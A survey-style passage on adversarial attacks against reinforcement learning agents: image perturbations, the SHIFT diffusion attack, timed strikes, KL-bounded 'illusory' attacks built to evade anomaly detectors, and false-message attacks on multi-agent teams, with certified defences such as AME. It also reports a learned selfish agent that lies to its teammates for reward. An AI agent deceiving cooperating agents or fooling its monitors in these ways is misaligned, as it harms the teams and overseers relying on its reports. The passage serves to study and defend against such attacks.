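A patch attack changes a connected region instead of scattered pixels. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, note that patch attacks do not need access to the whole sensor and usually assume the attacker can modify a physical object. Researchers have used them against cameras, laser scanners and systems that combine several sensors. Qu and colleagues suggest a sticker or faded paint on a stop sign as a physical version of their attack. But their attacker edited the resized image that enters the network and could choose new pixels on every frame, whereas a sticker stays on its object. Their results show how sensitive the networks are but do not establish whether a sticker would work.

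### Natural changes to the whole image

In 2023, Ezgi Korkmaz argued that robustness in deep reinforcement learning needed a new definition, and attacked agents with ordinary image changes: brightness and contrast, blur, small rotations and small shifts. These attacks require no knowledge of the victim's policy. A one-degree rotation moves the corner of an 84 × 84 image by about one pixel, which a person would hardly notice, but it can change some pixels by most of their range where a white ball meets a dark background.

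*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) repeats these attacks on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. It compares an undefended agent, one trained with the smoothness penalty, and one protected by DMBP, which uses a diffusion model to restore altered observations. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, and it can generate new images by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in repeated steps.

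| Change to the image | No defence | Smoothness penalty | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 |
| Rotation by 1° | −20 | −18 | 14.6 |
| Slight shift | −21 | −21 | 17.8 |

The smoothness penalty helps substantially against only one of the four changes. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, rotation and shift each left the agent with the penalty scoring lower than the undefended one. DMBP does much better because rotating the picture leaves the ball and paddle in the same relation to each other, so the recent history still shows what the picture should look like. After extra training on rotated and shifted images, DMBP scored 20 in Pong under a rotation of three degrees. These figures come from researchers proposing a rival attack, who had a reason to show that the older attack fails against DMBP. The figures still support Korkmaz's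 point about defences designed for small norms.

### False images of a different situation

Sun, Liu and colleagues propose SHIFT, an attack that changes what the image shows. In their main example, a car approaches a crossing with a pedestrian on it, and the false image shows an empty crossing. The attacker knows the true state and the victim's policy and defences.

Before the attack, the attacker trains two networks on unattacked play. One is a diffusion model that generates the next image from the last four images and actions. The other is an autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, and makes larger errors on unfamiliar images. At an attacked step, the attacker generates a false image by cleaning noise in five rounds, each of which combines three influences:

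1. The diffusion model steers the image towards one that could plausibly follow the recent history.
2. The gradient of Q(s, π(ŝ)) steers it towards an image ŝ that leads the victim to an action with low value in the true state s.
3. The gradient of the autoencoder's error steers it back towards images that look normal.

The method has two versions. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so most of the scene stays correct while a pedestrian or a car disappears. SHIFT-I uses the history the victim has seen, which may already be false, so it can build up an imaginary journey. For example, the camera images might show that the victim's car has passed a crossing before the car has reached it.

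The next table compares attacks on a Freeway agent protected by DP-DQN, which combines diffusion-based denoising with a cautious policy. An undefended agent scores 34.1 without an attack. The l_infinity attacks could change each pixel by up to 15/255, fifteen times the limit in the Atari certificates.

| Attack at every step | Reward | Steps with a changed action |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 29.0 | 3.2% |
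| Director and actor | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Rotation by 1° | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| Slight shift | 26.8 | 22.1% |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% |

Rotation changes more actions than SHIFT-O but costs the agent less reward, because SHIFT-O aims for harmful actions.

In Pong, SHIFT-I lowered the agent's score to −20.6 or less under each of the five defences tested. In Freeway, the agent with the smoothness penalty never scored below 19.4 and the WocaR agent never below 20.2, losses of about 43% and 41% against the undefended agent's normal score. These losses fall short of the claim by Sun, Liu and colleagues that SHIFT breaks all known defences and lowers rewards by more than half. Generating an image takes about 0.2 seconds, ten times as long as a PGD attack, which limits the attack to fairly slow control tasks.

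The evidence that the images look real is mixed. SHIFT's images had an average autoencoder error of about 1.0 on Freeway, against 3.5 to 6.1 for the l_infinity attacks, but SHIFT reduces this same error while generating each image. A detector of diffusion-generated images gives better evidence, since it flagged 98% of ordinary diffusion images of Pong but under 4% of SHIFT's. However, Sun, Liu and colleagues trained this detector only on real and ordinary diffusion images, and a defender who knew of the attack could also train it on SHIFT's images.

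### Choosing when to strike

In an episode of L steps, an attacker has 2^L ways to choose which steps to attack. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* limits the number of attacked steps to Γ, which is much smaller than L. Finding the best combination of steps and perturbations exactly is too hard, so the strategically-timed attack perturbs the observation when the difference between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions reaches a threshold. In Pong, this difference is small while the ball is far away and large when the agent must move to reach it. In one example, perturbing step 25 had no effect on the reward, but perturbing step 84 made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball.

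Qu and colleagues use a similar rule based on entropy, which measures how evenly the action probabilities are spread. SHIFT instead compares the highest and lowest Q-values, which measures how much the choice of action matters rather than how sure the agent is.

Limiting how often an attacker strikes weakens the attack more in some games than in others. With SHIFT-O limited to a quarter of the steps, the undefended Pong agent still scored −20.8. In Doom, an undefended agent that normally scores 75 scored 55 under the same limit, compared with −354 under constant attack. The corresponding limit means something different for SHIFT-I, which continues to show generated images between strikes to keep its imaginary journey consistent. The victim may therefore not see a true frame again after the first strike.

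A norm bound that allows an attack at every step overstates the threat from a timed attack, which perturbs only some steps, if each perturbation stays within the ε-ball. But if attacking less often lets the attacker make larger changes without raising an alarm, the bound understates the threat because it excludes those changes.

The SA-MDP equation for the strongest attacker extends directly to a limited number of strikes. Let G_m(s, ŝ) be the victim's expected value if it sees ŝ in state s and the attacker has m strikes left afterwards:

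G_m(s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV_m(s′)].

At each step the attacker either leaves the observation alone or uses a strike:

V_m(s) = min{ G_m(s, s), min over ŝ in B(s) of G_{m−1}(s, ŝ) }.

V_0 is the value without an attack. In a small environment, the table only needs to be Γ + 1 times as large as before. A limit on timing is therefore as exact as a limit on size, and the two can be combined.

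### Staying statistically normal

Striking rarely helps an attacker to hide, but it does not limit how suspicious each strike looks. Franzmeyer and colleagues make detectability itself the budget. They assume a victim that records its observations and actions and tests whether they fit the unattacked environment. If P is the probability distribution of these records without an attack and P′ is the distribution under attack, the attacker must satisfy

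KL(P ‖ P′) = E_P[log P(τ) − log P′(τ)] ≤ κ,

where τ is one complete record and κ is the budget. The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

This budget limits every possible detector. If a detector raises false alarms at rate f and catches attacks at rate q, then

f log(f/q) + (1 − f) log((1 − f)/(1 − q)) ≤ κ.

If κ is 0.1 (using natural logarithms) and the false-alarm rate is 3%, a detector can catch at most about 17% of attacked episodes. The divergence adds up over independent episodes, so a detector that pools ten of them could detect the attack at most about 69% of the time. An attack with κ = 0, which Franzmeyer and colleagues call a perfect illusory attack, can't be detected however long the victim watches.

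They illustrate this with a task that lasts one step and starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 or state 2 with probability 2/3. The victim sees the state and picks one of two actions. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the expected reward from 1 to 0, but the victim sees state 1 twice as often as it would without an attack. A perfect illusory attacker always misreports state 1 but misreports state 2 only half the time. The victim sees state 2 with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3, the same as without an attack, and its expected reward falls to 1/6.

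In longer tasks, the perfect attacker needs a model of the environment and a symmetric distribution of starting states. It shows the victim a mirror image of the true starting state, then simulates how that false state would change in response to the victim's actions. The victim's observations follow the correct physics throughout but don't match what is happening in the real system.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers that do more damage but are somewhat easier to detect. The next table compares them with the learned attacker of Zhang and colleagues. Both kinds of attacker had an l_2 budget of 0.2 per step on rescaled observations, while the perfect attack had a budget of 1. Each attack cell gives the victim's reward, then the share of episodes in which an anomaly detector raised an alarm. The detector's false-alarm rate was about 3%.

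| Task | No attack | Learned attacker | Learned illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1387 / 100% | −980 / 3.6% | −1205 / 3.0% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 / 100% | 11 / 3.7% | 30 / 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2595 | −1644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 / 96% | −261 / 1.6% | 679 / 3.1% |

On CartPole, staying hidden barely weakens the attack, but on Hopper the perfect attack removes less than a third of the reward. On HalfCheetah, the detector raised fewer alarms under the learned illusory attack than under no attack, probably because it flags only unusual observations and the attack produced very ordinary ones.

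Ten graduate students also watched videos of CartPole and Pendulum. They marked 81% of the learned attacker's videos as different from an introductory clip, compared with 32% of the illusory attack videos and 34% of the unattacked ones. The sample is too small to show that people cannot tell illusory attack videos from unattacked ones.

These results come from tasks with short lists of sensor readings. Sun, Liu and colleagues say the method does not scale to images, which was one of their reasons for building SHIFT. The attack also depends on the victim having no other source of information. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim receives no independent reward signal during the attack, and a single trustworthy observation could reveal that a journey is imaginary.

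### Budgets and proofs

Norm bounds have two advantages over a requirement that an image "looks plausible". Anyone with the true and false observations can check a norm by subtraction, and a precise set of allowed changes makes proofs possible. Sun, Liu and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They define a valid state as one that some policy could reach, and a realistic image as one within a fixed l_2 distance of a valid state. Because nobody can list the valid states of a complex environment, they use the autoencoder's error instead. They also count an image as changed in meaning if the nearest valid state is not the true one, so moving the camera by a millimetre in a driving simulator would count.

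The other alternatives are easier to state precisely.

| Attack | Budget | What can be proved |
|---|---|---|
| l_p | Size ε | Bounds on actions and total reward |
| Few pixels or a patch | Number of pixels or patch size | Bounds on actions, by checking every placement |
| Rotation or shift | Angle or distance | Bounds on actions, by checking the whole range |
| Timed | Number of strikes Γ | Worst-case value in small environments |
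| SHIFT | Share of steps; realism score | No bound on the victim's loss |
| Illusory | KL divergence κ | A limit on every detector |

The main obstacle to certificates for altered pixels is the number of cases. Interval bounds can test one pixel at a time by letting it take any value, which requires 7,056 calculations per frame. If any four pixels can change, there are about 10^14 possible sets of four, too many to check separately, but a 2 × 2 patch has only 6,889 possible positions. Rotations are simpler still because a single number describes the change, so a certificate could divide the range of angles into short intervals.

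The KL budget can be used to prove results about detection, but it does not protect an ordinary policy. The perfect illusory attack has a divergence of zero and still reduces the reward on CartPole from 500 to 30. This is possible because the budget limits what the victim sees, while the reward depends on the true state. A useful guarantee would need another assumption, such as one sensor that the attacker cannot reach. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend hardening the observation channels.

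Schott and colleagues base the attacker's budget on how much reward remains achievable. They prove that if the strongest attack would reduce every action to the same minimum value, the worst attack within their limit leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so the best policy without an attack is still a best policy under it. This is useful for training, but a real attacker has no reason to leave any reward achievable.

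Some of the alternatives also use norms. To train their illusory attacks, Franzmeyer and colleagues approximate the KL divergence by the squared l_2 distance between the false observation and the one predicted from the previous false observation. SHIFT defines realism by the l_2 distance to the nearest valid state. Both measure distance from something plausible to the victim, which may be far from the true observation.

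The argument for norm bounds therefore holds against SHIFT, but not against limits on pixels, angles or strikes, which are just as precise. A precise set of allowed changes can also be the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues' Pong agent had a certificate for every action, but an agent trained with the same kind of penalty lost every point when Sun, Liu and colleagues shifted the picture slightly.

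## What may an attacker do when it controls a few messages?

An agent that cannot trust its own sensors could ask its teammates what they see. Several independent reports would expose many of the false observations described above, unless the attacker has also tampered with the reports. Research on message attacks considers an attacker who controls some of the teammates' messages.

### The sparse message model

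In the model of Sun and colleagues, the attacker may replace up to C of the victim's N−1 messages with anything at all. If the true list is m = (m_1, …, m_{N−1}), the victim can receive any member of the set

B_C(m) = { m′ : m′_j ≠ m_j for at most C values of j }, where C < (N−1)/2.

The attacker may choose different messages to falsify at each step and may write the false messages by any method, whether or not it knows the victim's policy. The victim does not know which messages are false, but the attack does not change the victim's own observations.

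C must be a whole number, so the limit is strict for small teams. The attacker can control up to four of the nine messages the victim receives in a team of ten, but only one of three in a team of four. In a team of two or three, C is zero because a single false message would make up at least half of what the victim receives.

Sun and colleagues allow changes of any size because many realistic attacks make large ones. For example, replacing a word in a sentence or shifting the bits of a signal can be a very large change in l_p norm. The model also covers faults, such as a broken GPS unit that reports a position on another continent, because an accidental error is no worse than the worst deliberate one.

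A single false message can mislead an agent that combines its messages carelessly. For example, a drone might fly to the average of the positions it receives. If eight teammates report 10 and the attacker makes the ninth report 1,000, the average is 120, and a larger false value would move it further. If the drone used the median instead, it would still fly to 10.

### Why half is the limit

Suppose a robot receives four messages about a bridge. Two say it is open and two say it is closed. The bridge may be open, with an attacker controlling the two "closed" messages, or closed, with an attacker controlling the two "open" ones. The robot receives the same input in both cases, so it crosses with the same probability q. It therefore acts correctly with probability q if the bridge is open and 1−q if it is closed. One of these is at most 1/2, so no rule for combining the messages does better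 than a coin toss in the worst case. If the attacker controls more than half of the messages, it decides the outcome of every majority vote.

The robot may have other evidence, such as its own view of the bridge or the knowledge that bridges on this road are rarely closed. Memory helps if the same teammates lie every time, but under this threat model the attacker can switch to other messages at each step.

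An honest majority is enough only if the honest messages carry the same information. If only one drone out of ten can see an obstacle, an attacker with C = 1 can remove the only warning by replacing that drone's message. If r teammates can see a fact, the bridge argument applies to those r messages, and the attacker needs only half of them. With three witnesses among nine senders, two false messages are enough, although the model allows four. Sun and colleagues recognise this, since their defence relies on honest messages containing overlapping information.

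False information can also spread through honest agents, because in many systems what an agent sends depends on what it has just received. C counts only the messages that the attacker alters. One captured agent could therefore influence all nine messages that reach a victim a step or two later, even though eight of them come from honest senders and arrive as sent.

### Altering, injecting and broadcasting

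Standen and colleagues distinguish attackers who intercept and alter messages from those who inject new ones. Altering a message removes a true report as well as adding a false one, so a victim with nine true messages loses its honest majority after five alterations, but not until nine injections. An attacker who can freely invent senders will soon reach nine, so limiting injections requires checking who is sending. The sparse model avoids this problem by fixing the number of messages at one per teammate.

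An attack can also target one agent or all of them. Ten drones have 90 one-way links between them. A captured drone that broadcasts a lie corrupts nine of these links, but each teammate receives only one false message. Four captured drones corrupt 24 links to the six honest drones, and each honest drone still receives five true messages out of nine. An attacker near one drone's antenna who alters five incoming messages corrupts only five links, but leaves that drone with four true messages out of nine, which exceeds the limit. C therefore measures how many of the messages one victim receives are false, which may have little to do with the attacker's total effort.

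The broadcast attackers in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) are captured agents that otherwise act normally. Each works out the message it would normally send, then adds a perturbation or blends one in. A neural network learns the perturbation by reinforcement learning. Its reward is the negative of the team's reward, minus a penalty on the squared distance between the true and false messages, so a false message can differ greatly from the true one if it does enough damage. The formal model allows several captured agents, although Sun and colleagues describe the defence built on it as one against a single false message. Xue and colleagues assume that captured agents do not cooperate, because communicating with each other might expose them.

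This attacker has no access to the team's networks. Ma and Li (2023), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack on Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that someone who has captured an agent can easily read that agent's network, and they use it as a stand-in for the victim:

1. The attacker takes the messages that the captured agent received at the previous step, because all agents send simultaneously and the current messages have not yet arrived.
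2. It uses the gradient of the captured agent's own policy to find the change to each message that would make the agent's best action less likely.
3. It averages these changes, keeps only the sign of each number, and shifts each number in the outgoing message by ε in that direction.

With ε = 0.3, the attack reduced a team's success rate from 100% to 72.8%, while Xue and colleagues' method, under a comparable limit, reduced it only to 98.0%. The test used only two agents, which looked for a stationary target on a 3 × 3 grid. The sparse message model also does not cover a team of two.

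An interceptor may have access to every message. The attacker in *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, by Wu, Ye and colleagues, sits between the robots and flips bits in their 16-bit messages. It learns from recorded observations, messages and actions, without interacting with the robots during training or seeing their rewards. Its training objective penalizes the number of bits it flips. In one pursuit task, it learned to flip about 7.5% of the bits, or slightly more than one per message on average. An attacker who flips one bit in every message changes very little in total but has C = N−1, so the sparse model excludes it. Wu and colleagues contrast their attack with Sun and colleagues' limit on false messages.

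### Agents that learn to lie

An agent can send false messages without wanting to cause harm. In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) trained teams to cooperate on three grid tasks. In two of them, six agents earned rewards by being the first to visit a cell. In the third, 16 agents had to reach their own destinations without occupying the same cell. The researchers then replaced one agent with a selfish one, which learned to maximise its own reward while the others' policies stayed fixed.

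The table gives the average reward per agent. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for the cooperative agents and the second for the selfish one.

| Task | Cooperative team | Selfish agent, no messages from it | Selfish agent with messages | After the team retrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 67.1 | 58.6 / 45.5 | 45.6 / 103.7 | 60.8 / 32.9 |
| Coverage of one side | 52.9 | 47.5 / 27.6 | 34.8 / 90.9 | 50.8 / 10.4 |
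| Path planning | 29.1 | 28.0 / 17.8 | 8.9 / 37.7 | 27.1 / 5.6 |

Being able to send messages raised the selfish agent's reward by 112% to 229%. In path planning, one lying agent among 16 reduced the others' reward by more than two thirds. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained another network to reconstruct an agent's observations from its messages, to find out what the selfish agent was sending. In the coverage tasks, the honest agents' messages accurately showed where they had been, while the selfish agent's messages gave a false picture of where it had been.

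When the other agents resumed training alongside the selfish agent, they recovered most of their losses, and the selfish agent earned less than it had when it sent no messages. Messages also did not affect rewards in an environment where the agents did not compete for the same cells. The selfish agent is a milder threat than the attacker in the sparse model, even with C = 1, because it harms the team only when it gains by doing so.

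### Small changes in cooperative driving

*Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies vehicles that share information from their laser scanners to detect nearby objects. The task involves no reinforcement learning, but the vehicles exchange messages in much the same way as reinforcement learning agents. The data came from real driving logs, with the other vehicles' views simulated. Each vehicle runs the first layers of the same neural network on its own scan and sends the resulting feature map, a large grid of numbers. The receiver combines these maps with its own and marks the position of each object.

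The attacker may change every number in its feature map by up to ε = 0.1, an l_infinity limit. An attacker could send anything, but Tu and colleagues chose small changes because a message that looks normal is hard to catch. Random changes of the same size had no effect on object detection. The next table gives the average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 100, for attackers who know the network. Vehicle counts include the attackers, who coordinate their changes.

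| Vehicles | No attack | One attacker | Two attackers | Three attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | – | – |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 28.3 | 12.1 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 54.5 | 35.1 |

More honest vehicles weaken the attack, but two attackers among six vehicles still reduce the score by 38 points. They control only two of the five incoming messages, which the sparse model allows. An honest majority helps only if the receiver combines messages in a way that uses that majority. When Tu and colleagues replaced an averaging step in the network with a median, the score with six vehicles and one attacker rose from 76.2 to 86.3, while the score without an attack fell from 92.9 to 90.8.

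Attackers are also much stronger when they cooperate. Two attackers among four vehicles reduced the score to 39.0 when each planned alone and to 28.3 when they planned together. Xue and colleagues assume that captured agents work separately, which makes the threat they consider considerably weaker.

The half limit does not apply to small changes. Tu and colleagues trained a network against three attackers among four vehicles, so every message the victim received was altered. The network scored 88.5 under that attack and 89.6 without one. The victim had its own scan, but it did better than the 82.2 that two vehicles achieve without an attack, so the altered messages were probably still useful. A message changed by at most 0.1 per number keeps much of its true content, whereas an arbitrary replacement may keep none.

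### Finding the weakest messages

The attackers described so far do not choose which messages to alter by how much harm each would do. Standen and colleagues make this choice part of the attack. Their attacker may alter k messages to one victim at each attacked step, change each message by an l_2 distance of at most Δ, and attack only some of the steps. It knows the agents' networks and uses gradients to decide where to strike:

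1. For each agent, it computes the gradient of a loss function with respect to every number in the messages the agent receives. The loss function measures progress towards the attacker's aim.
2. It scores each message by adding up the absolute values of that message's gradients.
3. It adds up the k highest scores for each agent, and the agent with the largest total becomes the victim.
4. If this total exceeds a threshold, it attacks those k messages with projected gradient descent.

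For example, messages with gradients (0.2, −0.1), (0.9, 0.4) and (−0.3, 0.6) have scores of 0.3, 1.3 and 0.9. With k = 2, the attacker picks the last two, and the agent's total is 2.2.

The usual "untargeted" loss only makes the victim's preferred action less likely. If three actions have estimated values of 10, 9.9 and 2, moving the victim from the first to the second does almost no harm. Standen and colleagues' "maximum" loss pushes the victim towards the worst action, but this may be hard to achieve. Their "weighted" loss weights each action by how far its value falls below the best. In this example, the gaps are 0, 0.1 and 8, so the third action receives about 99% of the weight.

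Standen and colleagues tested the attack in thirty scenarios that combined five tasks, two communication methods and three attack rates. Agents either sent their full observations or used RIAL, in which they learned a code with four possible messages. The rival attacks chose the victim and the time by various rules from earlier work, and picked messages at random. The table gives the team's reward when the attacker struck at about half of the steps, with Δ = 1. Its ranked attack uses the maximum loss.

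| Task | Observations: no attack | Best rival attack | Ranked attack | RIAL: no attack | Ranked attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 1.56 | 0.83 | 1.39 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Pursuit on a grid | 42.4 | 35.6 | 34.6 | 38.8 | 38.7 |
| Pursuit with diagonal moves | 35.6 | 22.5 | 24.0 | 35.5 | 33.2 |
| Small traffic junction | −1.33 | −8.03 | −9.82 | −1.85 | −1.85 |
| Large traffic junction | −28.2 | −188.7 | −218.4 | −25.8 | −24.9 |

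In the large junction, where up to 20 vehicles share their observations, the ranked attack raised collisions per episode from 0.14 to 18. Standen and colleagues report that their attacks had the greatest impact in half of the thirty scenarios, where they improved on the rival attacks by an average of 42%.

Ranking the messages did about as well as choosing them at random, or better, in 29 of the 30 scenarios, though in many the difference was small. Ranking helped most in pursuit with diagonal moves. With the weighted loss and attacks at three quarters of the steps, it reduced the reward to 17.1, compared with 20.8 for random choice.

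The loss function mattered far more in the large junction. With ranked messages and attacks at half of the steps, the untargeted loss left the reward at −31.7 and the weighted loss reduced it to −210.6. Vehicles there can only stop or go, so both losses push the victim towards the same alternative, but they differ in when and whom they attack. If the network's scores give the preferred action probability p, the gradient of the untargeted loss is proportional to 1−p and that of the weighted loss to p. At p = 0.99, these factors are 0.01 and 0.99. The untargeted loss therefore directs attacks to moments when a vehicle is undecided and either action is probably adequate, while the weighted loss directs them to moments when one action is clearly better.

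RIAL was much harder to attack. In the large junction, the ranked attacks changed the victim's action in at most 2% of attempts. Standen and colleagues suggest defending such codes by replacing each incoming message with the nearest valid one. Two of RIAL's messages, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are a distance of 2 apart, so this correction would undo any change smaller than 1. It would not stop an attacker from replacing one valid message with another, which the sparse model allows.

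Some attacks increased the team's reward. In navigation with shared observations, the ranked attack with the maximum loss raised it from 1.56 to 1.98 when used at a quarter of the steps. Standen and colleagues conclude that the agents were not as well trained as their method assumes. Three of the five tasks have teams of three, so one altered message is half of the messages the victim receives. The experiments vary the share of attacked steps but not k, so they do not show how the damage grows with the number of false messages.

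The models differ in several respects at once.

| Model | Who alters messages | How many | Change to each message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Interceptor or captured agents | Fewer than half of those reaching a victim | Anything |
| Xue and colleagues | Captured agents acting separately | One per captured agent, broadcast | Penalty on squared distance |
| Ma and Li | Captured agent whose network is known | One, broadcast | At most ε per number |
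| Wu and colleagues | Interceptor | All | Penalty on flipped bits |
| Blumenkamp and Prorok | Selfish agent | One, relayed by others | Whatever it learns to send |
| Tu and colleagues | Captured vehicles | One to three in tests | At most ε per number |
| Standen and colleagues | Interceptor | k, to one victim | l_2 distance of at most Δ |

### Is it realistic to assume an honest majority?

Sun and colleagues justify the limit on C mainly by arguing that an attacker needs resources to take over each channel and would probably be noticed if it altered most of a team's messages. They add that hardware failures usually affect only a limited share of communications.

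The argument from attacker effort is strongest when the channels are protected separately. If every drone has its own encryption key and a different operating system, capturing the fifth takes about as much effort as capturing the first. But an attacker who controls a relay or the victim's receiver can alter all the messages after one break-in. Wu and colleagues assume an interceptor with this kind of access.

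Shared software has a similar effect, because an attacker can use the same flaw to capture every drone. Suppose each of nine teammates has a 10% chance of being captured. If the captures are independent, the chance that five or more are captured is about 0.09%. If all nine share one flaw that the attacker has a 10% chance of finding, that chance rises to 10%. The expected number of captured teammates is 0.9 in both cases, but the risk of losing the honest majority is more than a hundred times greater in the second.

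Sharing a neural network also helps an attacker to design false messages. Tu and colleagues studied vehicles that all run the same network, so an attacker who captures one vehicle can read the network that its victims use. In tests with two vehicles, an attacker with this knowledge reduced the detection score from 82.2 to 7.6. When the attacker instead trained its own network with the same design and data, the score fell only to 81.3, because two separately trained networks can represent the same scene with very different numbers. Training the substitute to imitate intercepted messages reduced the score to 72.5. Giving each vehicle a separately trained network would therefore make subtle attacks harder, but the vehicles would need some way to read each other's messages. The experiments do not measure how many vehicles a single software flaw would expose.

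Agents that use the same network can also make the same mistake without being compromised. If a sticker on a road sign fools the network that every car uses, each car that sees the sign will report the same error, and the false messages may outnumber the true ones.

Sun and colleagues also argue that message attacks are harder to trace than attacks through another agent's actions. If an attacker forces a teammate to act strangely, that teammate will earn less reward, and somebody may notice. The teammate continues to behave normally if the attacker alters only its messages. For this reason, the captured agents in Xue and colleagues' work follow their usual action policy.

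A defender can look for evidence of an attack in the messages as well as in the agents' behaviour. Blumenkamp and Prorok decoded a selfish agent's messages and could read its false claims. Xue and colleagues train a detector to pick out suspicious messages, although they acknowledge that an attacker who knows about it can adapt. If a team broadcasts its messages and an attacker alters one on its way to a single victim, the other agents still receive the true version, and comparing copies would reveal the change. Large changes are the easiest to spot, which is why Tu and colleagues keep theirs small.

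The two arguments are also in tension, because the first relies partly on an attacker being noticed before it controls most of the messages, while the second relies on false messages being hard to trace. If false messages are as hard to trace as Sun and colleagues suggest, the risk of detection will do little to keep C below half, and the limit will depend almost entirely on the resources needed to control each additional channel.

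## Can an agent be guaranteed to act well when some messages are false?

If fewer than half of an agent's messages are false, a majority vote can override them, but an ordinary neural network does not take a vote. For their sparse message model, Sun and colleagues designed the Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), which makes the agent take a vote, and proved guarantees for that vote. To their knowledge, AME was the first certified defence against false messages in multi-agent reinforcement learning. The peer-reviewed version of their paper is *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning Against Adversarial Multi-Agent Communication* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2023).

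### Deciding by small groups of messages

To ablate a message is to leave it out. AME trains a policy that sees only k of the N−1 messages at a time. Training takes place without an attacker:

1. The agent receives its own observation and N−1 messages.
2. It picks k of the messages at random and ignores the rest.
3. Its policy, called the ablation policy, chooses an action from the agent's own history and these k messages.
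4. An ordinary learning algorithm updates the policy.

At run time, when some messages may be false, the agent uses the same policy many times per step:

1. It lists every possible group of k messages.
2. It runs the ablation policy on each group, which gives one proposed action per group.
3. If actions come from a fixed list, such as compass directions, it takes the one with the most votes. If they are numbers, such as a speed and a steering angle, it takes the median of each number separately.

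With N = 10 and k = 2, nine messages form 36 pairs, so each decision requires 36 runs of the network. Training takes no more computation than usual because there is only one policy to train. If k = N−1, there is only one group, so the method provides no defence.

### How many votes are enough?

A false message can affect only the groups that contain it. The number of groups with at least one false message is

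T = (N−1 choose k) − (N−1−C choose k).

The first term counts all the groups, and the second counts those with only true messages. In the worst case, the attacker controls all T votes from the remaining groups, so an action with more than T votes has at least one vote from a group with only true messages. With N = 10, C = 2 and k = 2, the seven true messages form 21 pairs, which leaves 15 pairs with at least one false message. An action with at least 16 votes therefore has at least one vote from a pair of true messages.

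The median needs a majority of groups with only true messages:

(N−1−C choose k) > ½ (N−1 choose k).

When this holds, the median must lie within the range of values that the honest groups propose, because otherwise more than half of the values would be on one side of it.

The table shows both conditions for N = 10 and C = 2.

| k | Groups | Only true messages | At least one false | Votes needed | Median condition | Groups containing a given message |
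|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 3 | Holds | 11% |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | 15 | 16 | Holds | 22% |
| 3 | 84 | 35 | 49 | 50 | Fails | 33% |
| 4 | 126 | 35 | 91 | 92 | Fails | 44% |

At k = 3, only 35 of the 84 groups are free of false messages, so the median condition fails. An action could still collect 50 votes, but at least 15 would come from groups with a false message. The median condition always holds at k = 1 if fewer than half of the messages are false. With nine senders, it allows k up to 4 if one message is false, but only k = 1 if three or four are.

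An agent can check the vote condition at every step by counting votes, but it has to assume a value for C and cannot tell from the count whether the real number of false messages is higher. At k = 2, two false messages cannot break the condition if at least 16 of the 21 honest pairs agree. If the honest pairs split 12 to 9, the attacker can win by giving 15 votes to a third action that no honest pair supports.

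### From pixels to messages

AME adapts a defence for image classifiers by Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, who consider an attacker able to change a few pixels by any amount. Their classifier keeps k randomly chosen pixels out of d, replaces the rest with a value that means "no information", and labels the result. It repeats this many times and returns the most common label. If the attacker changes ρ pixels, a random sample includes at least one of them with probability

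Δ = 1 − (d−ρ choose k) / (d choose k).

The attack can change each label's expected vote share by at most Δ, so a label whose expected share was above 0.5 + Δ still wins.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. When it kept 45 pixels, the classifier was about 97% accurate, and its guarantee for the median image covered any change to 8 pixels. With these values, Δ is about 0.38, so the winning label needs about 88% of the votes. When it kept 5 pixels, accuracy fell to about 32%.

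An image has too many groups of 45 pixels to list, so Levine and Feizi rely on random samples, and their guarantee holds only with high probability. Sun and colleagues point out that this probability shrinks over an episode. If the guarantee holds independently at each step with probability 99.9%, it holds at all 200 steps of an episode with probability of only 82%. Teams of agents exchange few enough messages that AME can usually check every group, which removes this source of error. AME adds the median for continuous actions and a bound on the reward of a whole episode.

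AME's guarantee for a single decision is weaker than Levine and Feizi's, though. They guarantee that the attack does not change the label. To guarantee that the attack does not change the action, an agent with nine senders, C = 2 and k = 2 would need 34 of the 36 votes, because up to 15 of those could come from pairs with a false message, and the remaining 19 are just over half. AME's threshold of 16 votes guarantees only that at least one vote for the action came from a pair with no false message.

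### What the attacker can still do

This weaker guarantee leaves the attacker some control. Suppose 17 of the 21 honest pairs vote for north and 4 vote for east. If the attacker makes the other 15 pairs vote for east, east wins by 19 votes to 17. The certificate holds, but the agent takes an action that only 4 of the 21 honest pairs support.

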